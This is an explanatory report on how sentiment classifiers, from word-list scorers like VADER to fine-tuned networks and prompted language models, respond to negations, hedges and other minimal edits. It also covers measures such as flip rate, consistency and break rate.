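# How sentiment classifiers respond to single-word changes and hedged rewrites

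## What a sentiment score is and how small edits test it

Sentiment analysis automatically estimates how positive or negative a text is. The result can be a label such as "positive" or "neutral", a star rating, or a number between 0 and 1 for how positive the text is (Mohammad, 2020, *Sentiment Analysis*, a survey of the field). A sentiment classifier is any system that maps a text to such a label or score.

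Companies run sentiment classifiers on customer reviews. Researchers run them on headlines, novels and tweets, and on financial news to try to predict share prices. *InsurTech innovation using natural language processing* (2025) explores how insurers might use the wording of a business's reviews to judge its risk. Researchers also score text written by language models, for instance to compare how a model describes different groups of people. Most of these users average thousands of scores or feed them into another calculation instead of looking at them individually, and averaging removes random errors but not systematic ones. If a classifier lowers the score of every sentence that contains a hedge (a word such as "might" that weakens the writer's commitment to a claim), a cautious financial analyst will look pessimistic, and a language model that hedges more in its answers about one group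 will look biased against that group.

Changing one word or short phrase while leaving the rest of the text unchanged can expose such errors. This change is a minimal edit, and the texts before and after it form a minimal pair. The sentence "The service in Denver was good" is the example throughout.

### Three kinds of classifier

A word-list scorer uses a dictionary that gives each word a fixed sentiment value. VADER is a widely used example. The version in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, by Hutto, Klein and colleagues, looks up each word and adjusts its value if a negator ("not", "never") or a degree adverb ("very", "slightly") is among the three words before it. It then adds up the values and scales the sum s to between −1 and 1 with the formula s / √(s² + 15). If "good" had a value of 2 (an invented number), the Denver sentence would score 0.46. Putting "not" directly before "good"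 multiplies the word's value by −0.74, which would change the score to −0.36. Other scorers use different arithmetic. TextBlob, the package used in the insurance work, averages the values of the words it finds.

A fine-tuned network has no such rules, so whatever effect "not" has on its output comes from the training data. Developers first train the network on a very large body of raw text. For BERT, one of the best-known of these networks, this was about 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 800 million words of books, according to Mohammad. Developers then train the network again on a much smaller set of sentences, perhaps a few thousand, that people have labelled for sentiment. The network computes one unbounded number, a logit, for each label and converts the logits into probabilities.

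The third kind is a prompted language model. The user asks it, for example, to rate the sentiment of a review from −5 to 5, and it returns a number as text. This needs no labelled data, but the wording of the instruction can affect the score. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models rate the same texts on 16 scales and converted all the scores to a range from 0 to 1. Changing one feature of the scale, such as the number of points or the presence of negative numbers, moved the scores by about 0.10 on average and put roughly 20% of the texts into a different third of the range. These figures also cover political leaning and toxicity. Toxicity scores moved most, so the figures for sentiment alone may well be lower.

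Prompted models can also give different outputs when the input stays the same. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), a model rated fans' experiences from their written comments three times. Any two runs gave the same rating in 87% of cases, and nearly all the rest differed by one point. In a similar exercise, *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) found 79% exact agreement between two prompts given to GPT-4.1, but only 47% when the smaller GPT-4.1-mini replaced it. These are ratings of experiences, not sentiment labels, so the percentages do not carry over directly. An experimenter still has to hold the model, prompt and scale fixed, and rerun the unedited text, before attributing a change in the output to an edit.

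### From logit to probability

A network with two labels needs only one logit, z. The sigmoid function converts it into the probability of "positive":

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, which is normally the boundary between the labels. The probability changes quickly with the logit near that point and hardly at all far from it, so the same change in the logit can have very different effects on the probability. Both edits in the table below lower the logit by 2.

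| Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 0.998 | 0.982 | stays positive |
| 1 | −1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | flips to negative |

An edit that lowers the logit from 1 to −1 changes the probability about thirty times as much as one that lowers it from 6 to 4, although the network's response, a drop of 2 in the logit, is the same in both cases. The odds of "positive", p / (1 − p), equal e^z, where z is the logit, so subtracting 2 from the logit always divides the odds by e², or about 7.4. From a logit of 6, the odds fall from 403 to 1 down to 55 to 1. From a logit of 1, they fall from 2.7 to 1 in favour to 2.7 to 1 against. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives a more extreme example, in which a rise from 99% to 99.9999% is less than one percentage point but requires an increase of 9.22 in the logit.

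With three or more labels, the network uses the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. For sentiment, the useful difference is the logit of "positive" minus the logit of "negative". With two labels, softmax gives exactly the sigmoid of that difference. "Logit" has two meanings, as *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) points out. Statisticians use it for log(p / (1 − p)), while machine-learning researchers use it for the raw numbers before softmax, which is the meaning used here.

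Measuring a score in probability rather than logit difference can alter a finding. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) examines a technique that replaces part of a network's internal activity with activity recorded on another input, to locate where the network processes a piece of information. In one experiment, the ratio expressing the importance of a single word position was 4.33 in probability and 1.22 in logit difference. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends logit differences for most exploratory work because probabilities depend exponentially on the logits and can jump after a modest change.

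For trained classifiers, the size of an edit's effect is best compared in logits, and comparisons are safest within one network. Different models often have different absolute logit scales, as *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) notes, so a shift of 2 in one network may not match a shift of 2 in another.

The rule works differently for the other two kinds of classifier. VADER's squeezing formula flattens the ends of the range just as the sigmoid does. By the formula above, a "very" that adds 0.293 to the sum raises the final score by 0.05 if the sum was 2, but by only 0.006 if it was 8. It is therefore fairer to compare the sums before squeezing. With a prompted language model, the user often has only the number it returns, and a coarse scale can hide the effect of an edit completely. If the permitted answers are −1, 0 and 1, "good" and "fairly good" will probably both get a 1.

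Label changes need a separate count from score shifts, because users often act on the label, and the size of a shift does not determine whether the label changes. Jo and colleagues illustrate this with a toxicity scale cut into three equal parts, where a move from 0.30 to 0.36 crosses a boundary but a move from 0.70 to 0.95 does not.

### Why the probability is not the strength of the praise

A sentiment classifier's probability measures how clearly a text belongs with the positive examples, so mild praise in plain words can score as high as strong praise. During training, "a pleasant film" and "a masterpiece" carry the same label, and the usual training objective pushes the probability of the correct label towards 1 for both. Training therefore gives little reason to treat a probability of 0.99 as stronger praise than one of 0.80.

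The insurance work shows this result on real reviews. It gave each classifier probability a plus or minus sign according to the label, and the resulting scores clustered near 1 for five-star reviews and near −1 for one-star reviews. The paper states that these scores reflect the model's confidence and do not directly capture intensity. Word-list scores centred on about 0.3 for five-star reviews and about 0 for one-star reviews. These scores look more graded, but they wrongly place the typical one-star review near neutral.

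Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts*, examined a common way of turning three labels into one scale. If the most probable label has probability p, the score is +p for positive, −p for negative and 0 for neutral. The scores clustered at zero and at the two ends. This is partly because the most probable of three labels must have a probability of at least one third, so the formula cannot produce a score between 0 and 0.33. The scores were still useful for ranking. On a corpus of fiction, hymns and poetry, one classifier's scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human ratings, compared with 0.49 for VADER. *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (2026) found the same combination on Facebook posts, which a fine-tuned classifier ranked well although its scores fell into three clumps. A probability can therefore help to order texts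 from negative to positive and still be a poor guide to how far apart they are.

Prompted language models are better at judging how positive or negative a text is. In *Beyond Sentiment Classification* (Fabozzi, Kim and Goetzmann, 2026), two annotators rated 1,177 short phrases from −100 to 100. On a measure of agreement where 100 is perfect and 0 is none, GPT-4 scored 93.3 without any special training, while a network fine-tuned to predict the number directly scored 0.8. The low score is weak evidence against such networks in general. The training set held only 706 phrases, and since all four untuned language models scored above 87, a result near zero looks more like a failed training run than a limit of the design.

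### What the correct response to an edit is

An edit tests a classifier only if someone has decided beforehand whether and how the output should change. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) builds this idea into CheckList, a test method that includes edits that should leave the prediction unchanged and edits that should shift it in a known direction. For sentiment, it helps to sort minimal edits into three classes.

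- **Edits that reverse the sentiment.** "The service in Denver was not good" should receive a negative label. Reversal is not always symmetrical, since "not poor" is hardly the same as "good", and CheckList accepts either "positive" or "neutral" for a negated negative.
- **Edits that change its strength.** "Very good" should score higher than "good", and "fairly good" lower, usually with the same label. Hedges belong here too: Mohammad lists "may be good", "was good" and "was not good" as phrases that a system should interpret differently. How far the score ought to move is a question for human readers, whose ratings of modified words supply the yardstick.
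- **Edits that leave it alone.** Replacing Denver with Boston should change neither the label nor, beyond the noise of repeated runs, the score.

The class depends on the meaning of the whole sentence. In another of Mohammad's examples, "unpredictable" is negative when it describes a car's steering and positive when it describes a film script, so swapping one neutral noun for another can reverse the sentiment.

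A pass mark can also be too lenient. One CheckList test adds a negative phrase such as "You are lame" to a tweet and records a failure only if the sentiment score rises by more than 0.1. A classifier whose score did not change would pass. A classifier would also pass on any tweet it had already given a positive probability above 0.9, because the probability cannot exceed 1.

### Measuring the response

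The score shift is the score after an edit minus the score before it. The flip rate is the share of edited texts whose predicted label differs from the original's. A classifier is over-sensitive to an edit if its output changes when the sentiment did not, and under-sensitive if its output stays the same when the sentiment changed. The table applies these terms to an imaginary two-label network that gives the original Denver sentence a logit of 3.0, or a probability of 0.95.

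| Edit | Logit | Score shift | Probability | Label | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "was not good" | 0.8 | −2.2 | 0.69 | positive | under-sensitive: the label should have flipped |
| "was fairly good" | 2.2 | −0.8 | 0.90 | positive | right direction, right label |
| "was very good" | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.95 | positive | under-sensitive: the score should have risen |
| "in Boston" | −0.3 | −3.3 | 0.43 | negative | over-sensitive: nothing should have changed |

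The flip rate over the four edits is 25%, and the one flip is a mistake. This pooled rate means very little, because the rate should be close to 100% for edits that reverse the sentiment and close to zero for neutral swaps. A useful test therefore reports the flip rate for each class of edit, along with the score shift. In the "not good" row, the network responded strongly to the negation, but the score started at 3.0 and the shift was too small to cross the boundary.

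For the same reason, a flip rate depends on the texts that the experimenter chose. If the original sentence had started at 1.5, the same shift of −2.2 would have flipped it. Mildly worded texts score close to the boundaries and are also harder to classify accurately. *Measuring Sentiment News with Transformer-Based Language Models* (2026), which cut a continuous score into three labels at −0.33 and 0.33, found that most disagreements with human readers were over articles whose sentiment was weak or ambiguous. The flip rate also depends on the width of the neutral zone. Ribeiro and colleagues counted any positive probability between one third and two thirds as neutral for the networks they fine-tuned, and under that rule the Boston sentence would be neutral instead of negative. Flip rates from two tests are therefore comparable only if the tests have comparable starting scores and boundaries.

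## How readers and word-list scorers treat negations, modals and degree adverbs

In *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) used ratings of 3,207 terms to measure how much words such as "not" and "might" change the sentiment people perceive. About half the terms (1,621) were single positive or negative words from everyday English, such as "favor" and "severe". The rest were common phrases that combine such a word with one or more modifiers, such as "did not harm" and "would be very easy". The 64 modifiers included negators, degree adverbs and modals (verbs such as "can", "might" and "must" that express possibility, obligation or a hypothetical case).

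### How the ratings work

People find it hard to mark thousands of words consistently on a scale, so the researchers asked for comparisons instead. In this method, best-worst scaling, a rater reads four terms and picks the most positive and the most negative. The two answers settle five of the six pairwise comparisons among the four terms. Ten people answered each of 6,414 sets of four, and the researchers discarded anyone who got fewer than 70% of a group of check questions right. A simple formula turns the answers into scores from −1 to 1:

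score = share of answers that pick the term as most positive − share that pick it as most negative

Each term appeared in about eight sets, and each set received ten answers, so a term's score comes from about 80 answers. If people picked a term as most positive 50 times and as most negative 5 times, it would score 45/80, or 0.56. "Good" scored 0.556. To check the scores, the researchers split each set's answers into two halves and scored the terms from each half separately. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.98, although only 80% of individual answers matched the most common answer.

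A term's score depends on how often it ranks above the other terms in the list, so it resembles a rank more than a distance. A score of −0.833 for "severe" means that people picked it as the most negative of four terms almost every time, not that it is 83% as negative as a word can be.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad also measured the least perceptible difference between two terms' scores. When the scores are nearly equal, people should pick each term as the more positive about half the time, and their agreement should rise as the gap widens. The researchers grouped pairs of terms by the gap between their scores and found that agreement stayed above 50%, with 99.9% confidence, once the gap exceeded 0.069. This threshold applies to a group of people, since a slim majority can pass the test if there are enough answers, and a single reader may well not notice a difference of 0.069.

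### How much each kind of modifier changes a word

The analysis compares each phrase with its bare word, for instance "never good" with "good". It leaves out near-neutral words (scores between −0.3 and 0.3). In the table, "higher" and "lower" count the phrases that scored at least 0.069 above or below the bare word.

| Modifier | Bare word | Phrases | Average change | Higher | Lower | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
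| Negators | positive | 265 | −0.926 | 1 | 264 | 0 |
| Negators | negative | 71 | +0.791 | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| Modals | positive | 258 | −0.317 | 9 | 231 | 18 |
| Modals | negative | 72 | +0.238 | 54 | 8 | 10 |
| Degree adverbs | positive | 435 | 0.201 (absolute) | 106 | 212 | 117 |
| Degree adverbs | negative | 163 | 0.166 (absolute) | 42 | 68 | 53 |

Negation shifted all but one of the 336 negated phrases away from the sentiment of the bare word, and it shifted positive words further than negative ones. The size of the shift depends on the negator. For positive words, the average shift was −1.066 with "will not be", −1.030 with "cannot" and −0.959 with "not", but only −0.758 with "may not". Each average covers between 6 and 45 words, and the set of words varies by negator, so small differences between two negators mean little.

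Modals pull the scores of both positive and negative words towards neutral. "Would have been" lowered the scores of positive words most, by 0.491, while "might be" lowered them by 0.298 and "can" by 0.208. "Must be" lowered them by 0.287, almost as much as "might be", so doubt does not fully explain the effect. A likelier explanation is that every modal makes a claim less like a plain statement of fact, since someone who writes that the service "must be good" or "should be good" has not reported that it is.

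Degree adverbs had the weakest and least regular effects. The table shows only the size of their changes, not the sign, because they raised the scores of some words and lowered those of others. Kiritchenko and Mohammad put the share of phrases with no perceptible change at 35% for positive words and 37% for negative ones, though the counts in their own table give 27% and 33%. Even the same adverb can have opposite effects on different words, as when "certainly" raised "important" by about 0.21 and lowered "hope" by about 0.31.

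Only one intensifier, "highly", raised positive words consistently and by a clear amount. But "fairly", "relatively", "probably" and "too" all lowered them consistently, and "less" lowered them by 0.835, nearly as much as a negator. The ratings therefore don't support testing whether a classifier scores "very good" far above "good". It is safer to test whether it scores "fairly good" lower than "good".

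### Two simple rules for negation

Programmers have traditionally used one of two formulas for a negated word w. The first reverses the score:

score(not w) = −score(w)

The second shifts the score towards the opposite side by a constant b, where sign(score(w)) is +1 for a positive word and −1 for a negative one:

score(not w) = score(w) − sign(score(w)) × b

In the ratings, strong words moved further than weak ones, but by much less than twice their own scores. This counts against both a fixed shift, which moves every word by the same amount, and reversal, which moves each word by twice its score.

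Both rules can be badly wrong, as three words of similar strength show. The fixed-shift column uses b = 0.650, the average drop that "never" caused in positive words.

| Word | Score alone | Readers' score after "never" | Reversal | Fixed shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.556 | −0.542 | −0.556 | −0.094 |
| easy | 0.598 | −0.112 | −0.598 | −0.052 |
| better | 0.486 | +0.666 | −0.486 | −0.164 |

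The reversal rule predicts the score for "never good" almost exactly, and the fixed-shift rule comes close for "never easy". Both rules get "never better" badly wrong, probably because people read it as they would in "I've never felt better". No single value of the shift constant b would fit all three phrases, since "good" needs 1.098, "easy" needs 0.710 and "better" needs a negative value.

"Never better" is the only one of 265 phrases in which a negator raised the score of a positive word. It also distorts the average for "never", which looks like the weakest negator in the study. That average, −0.650, covers only seven words and would be about −0.79 without "better".

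"Good" and "easy" are stronger evidence against the rules. Their scores differ by 0.042, which is less than the least perceptible difference, yet "never good" and "never easy" differ by 0.430. A formula whose only input is the word's score must give both phrases nearly the same result, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. An accurate rule would need both the word and the negator as inputs. Mohammad describes a partial remedy in which researchers build two dictionaries from tweets, one for words that follow a negator and one for words that do not. Negation can then lower the scores of "good" and "easy" by different amounts, although the method still treats all negators alike.

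Zero on this scale is the point at which people picked a term as most positive and most negative equally often, so it is not necessarily neutral. However, moving the neutral point would not make the reversal rule accurate. The rule overestimates the change for both positive and negative words, so a move that reduced one error would increase the other.

The study's main limit is that people rated short phrases rather than full sentences. They judged "never easy" without knowing what was never easy, and a sentence can change a modifier's effect by supplying a topic, a contrast or a hint of sarcasm. The averages are a reasonable guide to the direction and rough size of an edit's effect, but they may not match how people would rate the Denver sentence. They also don't cover hedging clauses such as "I think", because the only modifiers tested were negators, modals and adverbs.

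### VADER step by step

VADER's numbers also come from human ratings. *Rules for sentiment classification* (O'Connor, 2020) reproduces much of the 2014 paper in which Hutto and Gilbert introduced VADER. Ten people rated each of more than 9,000 words, emoticons and abbreviations from −4 to 4. The researchers kept about 7,500 whose average rating wasn't zero and on which the raters didn't disagree widely. "Great" has a value of 3.1, "good" 1.9 and "horrible" −2.5.

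Hutto and Gilbert tested degree adverbs by writing several versions of each of 30 tweets, for example changing "Another good phone interview" to "Another extremely good phone interview". Thirty people rated the results. Adding the adverb raised the intensity by 0.293 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.227 to 0.360. VADER uses this average for every degree adverb on its list.

The code by Hutto and colleagues then works as follows for the word "good" in the Denver sentence:

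1. It looks up the word's value, 1.9.
2. It checks the word directly before "good", then the one before that, then the third. An intensifier adds 0.293 and a downtoner subtracts 0.293. At a distance of two words the amount shrinks to 95%, and at three words to 90%.
3. At each of the three positions, it also applies the −0.74 multiplier to the value so far if the word is a negator. This multiplier does not shrink with distance.
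4. It adds up the values of all the words in the text, here only one, and squeezes the sum with the formula given earlier.

For a negative word, the signs in the second step swap, so "very" makes "horrible" more negative. In their evaluation, Hutto and Gilbert counted scores between −0.05 and 0.05 as neutral. The next table gives the results for several versions of "The service in Denver was good".

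| Version | Calculation | Sum | Score | Score shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1.9 | 1.900 | 0.440 | – |
| very good | 1.9 + 0.293 | 2.193 | 0.493 | +0.052 |
| slightly good | 1.9 − 0.293 | 1.607 | 0.383 | −0.057 |
| not good | 1.9 × −0.74 | −1.406 | −0.341 | −0.782 |
| not very good | (1.9 + 0.293) × −0.74 | −1.623 | −0.386 | −0.827 |
| probably good | no change | 1.900 | 0.440 | 0 |
| might be good | no change | 1.900 | 0.440 | 0 |

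In the last two rows, "probably" and "might" are assumed to have no sentiment value of their own. Neither word is on VADER's lists of degree adverbs and negators, which appear in the documentation of NLTK, the programming library that distributes this version. A hedged version of the sentence therefore gets the same score as the blunt one.

VADER multiplies a negated word's score by −0.74, so "not good" is less negative than "good" is positive. Readers' ratings show the same pattern on average. But like any formula that depends only on the word's score, the rule treats words with similar scores alike, even when readers don't. Applied to the readers' own scores, it would put "never good" at −0.41 and "never easy" at −0.44, while readers put them at −0.54 and −0.11.

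The rule works less well for negative words. "Not horrible" has a sum of −2.5 × −0.74 = 1.85 and a score of 0.431, almost the same as "good". Mohammad cites a 2014 study by Zhu and colleagues in which negators often made negative words less negative but not positive. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's raters placed "did not harm" at 0.194, above zero but far below "good".

VADER strengthens "good" to "very good" before negating it, so it scores "not very good" as more negative than "not good". Many readers would expect "not very good" to be milder. The phrase ratings support neither ranking, since "not very" and "not" lowered positive words by almost the same amount on average, 0.961 and 0.959.

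One condition in the code multiplies a sentiment word's value by 1.25. It was apparently meant for phrases such as "never so good", but it also applies whenever "so" comes directly before the sentiment word and the word three places before the sentiment word has no sentiment value. "The service in Denver was so good" therefore scores 0.578, well above "very good" at 0.493. "Was not so good" scores −0.464, which is more negative than "not good", though it is a fairly gentle criticism.

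### VADER and the readers compared

Both scales run from −1 to 1, but a change of −0.8 on one is not the same as −0.8 on the other. The readers' scores are based on counts of their choices between terms, while VADER's are sums of ratings rescaled to fit that range. It is safer to compare each modifier's effect with the effect of "not" on the same scale, as the last two columns do.

| Modifier | Readers: average change in positive words | VADER: change in "good" | Readers: share of the effect of "not" | VADER: share of the effect of "not" |
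|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | −0.959 | −0.782 | 100% | 100% |
| less | −0.835 | −0.057 | 87% | 7% |
| may not | −0.758 | −0.782 | 79% | 100% |
| might be | −0.298 | 0 | 31% | 0% |

VADER shifts the score in the right direction for every modifier on its lists, and "not" correctly flips the label, but the relative sizes of the shifts are far off. The clearest error is "less", which VADER treats like "slightly". It subtracts only 0.293, so "less good" still scores 0.383 and is labeled positive. "Hardly", "barely" and "scarcely" get the same small deduction, although Mohammad lists "hardly" as a negation word. "Rarely" and "seldom" are on VADER's negator list, so "rarely good" gets a negative score while "hardly good" gets a positive one.

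For positive words, the average change in readers' ratings from degree adverbs was 22% of the average change from negation. VADER's corresponding figure for "good" is about 7%. Part of this gap may come from the rating methods. Hutto and Gilbert's raters scored whole tweets on a scale, and in "Yay. Another good phone interview" the sentiment of "Yay" stays the same whatever comes before "good". Best-worst scaling can turn a small difference in feeling between two terms into a larger difference in score if many other terms lie between them. The ratings therefore don't prove that 0.293 is too small, but they are evidence against using one number for every adverb, because "less" and most intensifiers had such different effects.

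These errors have little effect on VADER's results in ordinary tests. On about 4,000 tweets, its scores had a correlation of 0.881 with the average human rating, compared with 0.888 for individual human raters. When Hutto and Gilbert added their rules for punctuation, capital letters, degree adverbs, "but" and negation to other dictionaries and to trained classifiers, the correlations rose by only 5.2% on average and a measure of label accuracy by 2.1%. The sentiment words are probably enough to determine the sentiment of most tweets, so a scorer can do well on a random sample and still fail on minimal edits.

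### SO-CAL's different rules

*Lexicon-Based Methods for Sentiment Analysis* (Taboada, Brooke and colleagues, 2011) describes SO-CAL, an earlier word-list scorer with different arithmetic. SO-CAL's dictionaries give about 5,000 words a value from −5 to 5. A native English speaker assigned the values by hand, and three other researchers reviewed them. "Masterpiece" has a value of 5, "inspire" 2, "delay" −1 and "monstrosity" −5.

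Taboada and colleagues preferred rules to trained classifiers partly because of how each handles modifiers. Some classifiers of the time stored "good", "not good" and an intensified "good" as three unrelated features. Such a classifier needed enough training examples of each, and examples of "not good" didn't help it classify "not easy". With a rule-based method, a single rule for "not" applies to every word in the dictionary.

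In SO-CAL, an intensifier changes a word's value by a percentage. At 25%, "inspire" would rise from 2 to 2.5 and "masterpiece" from 5 to 6.25. VADER instead adds a fixed 0.293 to weak and strong words alike. The percentage rule fits the idea that "very" multiplies a quality, but readers' uneven responses to intensifiers are a problem for both rules.

SO-CAL handles negation by shifting a word's score a fixed amount toward the opposite sign. If the shift is 4, "masterpiece" scores 5 and "not a masterpiece" would score 1, a plausible reading as faint praise. Reversing the sign would instead give −5, as bad as "monstrosity", and multiplying by −0.74 would give −3.7. Negating "monstrosity" with the fixed shift would give −1, in line with the finding that negated negative words often stay negative. The shift works less well for weak words. "Delay" scores −1, so "no delay" would score 3, stronger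 praise than "inspire". A smaller shift would fix "no delay" but would score "not a masterpiece" as real praise.

SO-CAL also accounts for irrealis markers, words that present something as possible, desired or hypothetical instead of real. Modals are the typical case, and VADER has no rule for them, so it makes no correction. A rule that ignored every sentiment word in such a clause would score "might be good" as zero, which overcorrects compared with readers' ratings. Subtracting readers' average change for "might be" from the 0.556 score of "good" leaves 0.26, a little under half the original.

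Word-list scorers can handle exceptions such as "never better" with entries for whole phrases. SO-CAL's dictionaries allow such entries, which take priority over single words. For example, "funny" has a value of 2 but "act funny" has −1. VADER has a similar list of seven idioms, including "cut the mustard" and "kiss of death". An entry for "never better" would correct the score for that phrase, but someone has to think of every such phrase in advance.

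### Hedges that word lists miss

Some modifiers don't affect a word-list score simply because they aren't on the list. Kiritchenko and Mohammad name six modifiers that consistently made positive words less positive: "less", "too", "was too", "probably", "fairly" and "relatively". Of these, VADER's list of degree adverbs contains only "less". It also lacks "might", "may", "could" and "perhaps", but includes "kind of", "sort of" and "somewhat", so the effect of a hedge on the score depends on which word the writer chooses. Adding "somewhat" to "The service in Denver was good" lowers the score by 0.057, while adding "fairly" doesn't lower it unless "fairly" has a sentiment value of its own.

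A programmer could add the missing words in a few minutes, but the effect would be small. If "might" were a downtoner like the others, "might be good" would score 0.386 instead of 0.440, a drop equal to about 7% of the effect of "not". For readers, the corresponding figure was 31%, so modals would need their own, larger constant to match.

A second problem, which longer lists do not solve, is that a negator can be too far from the word it affects. VADER checks only the three words before a sentiment word, which Hutto and Gilbert found catches nearly 90% of the cases in which negation reverses a text's sentiment. In "I don't think the service in Denver was good", the negator is seven words before "good", so VADER misses it and returns 0.440, the same score as for the original sentence. Even if "I think" were on the list, it would also be too far from "good" to affect the score.

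Chen (2026), in *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, found similar gaps in word lists that measure how certain a speaker sounds. In interviews with the investor Ray Dalio, one list marked 547 sentences as highly certain because they contained words such as "never", "absolutely" or "everything". A language model labelled 135 of these sentences as hedged and 88 as neutral, so the two methods disagreed on 41% of the 547. One of the sentences contained "never absolutely totally confident", and the list counted "never" and "absolutely" as signs of certainty. Others began with "I think" or softened a strong word, as in "almost everything".

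These lists measure certainty, not sentiment, and Chen compared them with another automatic method instead of with human readers. VADER would handle some of the examples better because it contains "almost" and "sort of" and would apply "never" to "confident". But Chen's point about "I think" also applies to sentiment scoring. Chen argues that the phrase weakens the whole sentence that follows, while a word-list rule can only adjust the words near it.

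Some hedged judgements contain no softening word that could be added to a scorer's list. A polite guest might write "The service in Denver could have been better" instead of "The service in Denver was bad". If VADER's dictionary gives "better" a positive value, VADER will give the complaint a positive score, because it has no rule for "could have been", which reverses the meaning of "better" for readers.

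Companies have a reason to look for such wordings. Leippold (2023), in *Sentiment spin*, points out that they are adapting their disclosures to automated readers, and that finance researchers still use word lists widely because the method seems transparent. A published list also shows anyone who wants to manipulate the score which words to avoid. In an invented example, "The company made a loss" contains "loss", which any financial dictionary would count as negative, while "The company's costs exceeded its revenue" reports the same fact and may contain no negative words from the list.

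Leippold used GPT-3, an early large language model, to produce such rewrites from financial sentences that people had labeled for sentiment. According to the working-paper version, *Sentiment Spin* (2023), the rewrites succeeded against word-list methods for close to 99% of the negative sentences. Context-aware classifiers, such as those built on BERT, remained robust.

The 99% figure is not comparable with a flip rate for minimal edits, because GPT-3 could freely reword the sentence and remove every listed word. The figure also applies only to negative sentences, the ones a company would most want to disguise. The BERT result shows that avoiding listed words is not enough to mislead a classifier that uses context, but it does not show how such a classifier would respond to rewrites designed to fool it.

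## Trained classifiers tested on minimally edited sentences

Fine-tuned networks use context, but one that does well on an ordinary test set can still misread negation. Ribeiro and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a later network of the same design, on sentences from movie reviews. BERT labelled 92.7% of held-out sentences correctly and RoBERTa 94.8%. About 18% of those sentences contained a negation, and accuracy on them was almost as high, at 91.5% and 93.9%. The researchers then generated their own negated sentences, such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great". BERT got 74% of these wrong and RoBERTa 30%.

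### Why test accuracy hides the errors

Part of the explanation is that many negations in ordinary text don't affect the sentiment. In *Sentiment analysis is not solved!*, Barnes and colleagues (2019) trained four classifiers on six English datasets: BERT, two older kinds of neural network, and a simple model that ignores word order. In 80% of the negated sentences that the classifiers labelled correctly, the negation did not apply to the words that carried the sentiment, as in "I didn't book ahead, but the service was good" (an invented example). The figure was 25% for the negated sentences that they labelled incorrectly. Barnes and colleagues suggest that classifiers learn to ignore most negations.

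That habit lowers accuracy only slightly on an ordinary test. Suppose 18% of the test sentences contain a negation and three quarters of these negations are irrelevant to the sentiment. A classifier that ignored every negation would misclassify only 4.5% of the sentences for that reason, and could still score above 95%.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) describes a more general form of the problem. Datasets have systematic gaps, and researchers usually split one dataset at random into training and test sentences, so both parts have the same gaps. In one of its examples, the task is to decide whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where it does. A network can score well by learning this coincidence, because it also holds in the test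 set.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets. To make a contrast set, people who know the task well edit texts from the test set by hand, making the smallest changes they can that alter the correct label. Words that happen to go with one label mostly stay in place, so a network that relies on them will get the edited text wrong. One person could produce around 1,000 edited texts in about a week. The best models of the time scored lower on the edited texts than on the originals, by up to 25% on some datasets.

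One of the ten datasets contains film reviews from IMDb. An editor made one negative review positive by changing "The premise is promising, gags are copious" to "The premise is perfect, gags are hilarious" and replacing a clause saying that the film "fails miserably" to connect with its audience with one saying that it "creates a deep connection". These edits add several strongly positive words, so a classifier could label both versions correctly without following any single change. Success on such a pair is therefore weaker evidence than success on "good" and "not good". Gardner and colleagues also accept that a contrast set can show that a model is wrong near a particular text but cannot confirm that it is right there, because nobody can write every possible edit.

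### Scoring pairs instead of sentences

A classifier may label an edited text correctly but the original incorrectly, so accuracy on edited texts alone doesn't show that it follows the edit. Gardner and colleagues therefore also measure consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the classifier labels every text correctly. A 2017 contest, described below, instead used the break rate, the share of pairs in which a classifier labels exactly one of the two texts correctly.

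| Original | Edited | Consistent? | Counts as a break? |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | yes | no |
| right | wrong | no | yes |
| wrong | right | no | yes |
| wrong | wrong | no | no |

For pairs, these measures have a simple relation. If a is the accuracy on originals, b the accuracy on edited texts and c the consistency, then:

break rate = a + b − 2c

Consistency is at most the lower of the two accuracies and at least their sum minus 100%. With accuracies of 90% and 80%, for example, consistency is between 70% and 80%, and the break rate is between 10% and 30%.

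If the correct labels in each pair are opposites, a classifier that uses only "positive" and "negative" and always gives both texts the same label gets exactly one text right per pair. Its accuracy over all the texts is 50%, the same as random guessing would average, but its consistency is zero and its break rate is 100%. Guessing would give a consistency of 25% and a break rate of 50%, so the pair measures can distinguish a classifier that doesn't respond to edits from one that responds at random.

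### Build It Break It

In the 2017 contest "Build It Break It", some teams built sentiment classifiers for movie reviews and other teams tried to break them with minimal pairs. *Breaking NLP* (Mahler, Cheung and colleagues, 2017) describes one team's set of 99 pairs. The team edited sentences from the contest's test data and assigned the correct labels itself. The pairs broke the six competing systems at an average rate of 72.6%.

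By the definition of a break, the systems labelled both sentences correctly in at most 27.4% of pairs on average. The break rate is well above the 50% expected from guessing when the two sentences have opposite labels, probably because the systems often kept the same label after an edit that reversed the sentiment. In this report's terms, most of these failures were under-sensitivity.

The 12 pairs in which the edit was meant to leave the sentiment unchanged support that reading. None of the 12 broke more than half of the systems, while 72 of the other 87 pairs did. Mahler and colleagues think the 12 edited sentences kept enough clues to the original sentiment for most systems to classify them correctly.

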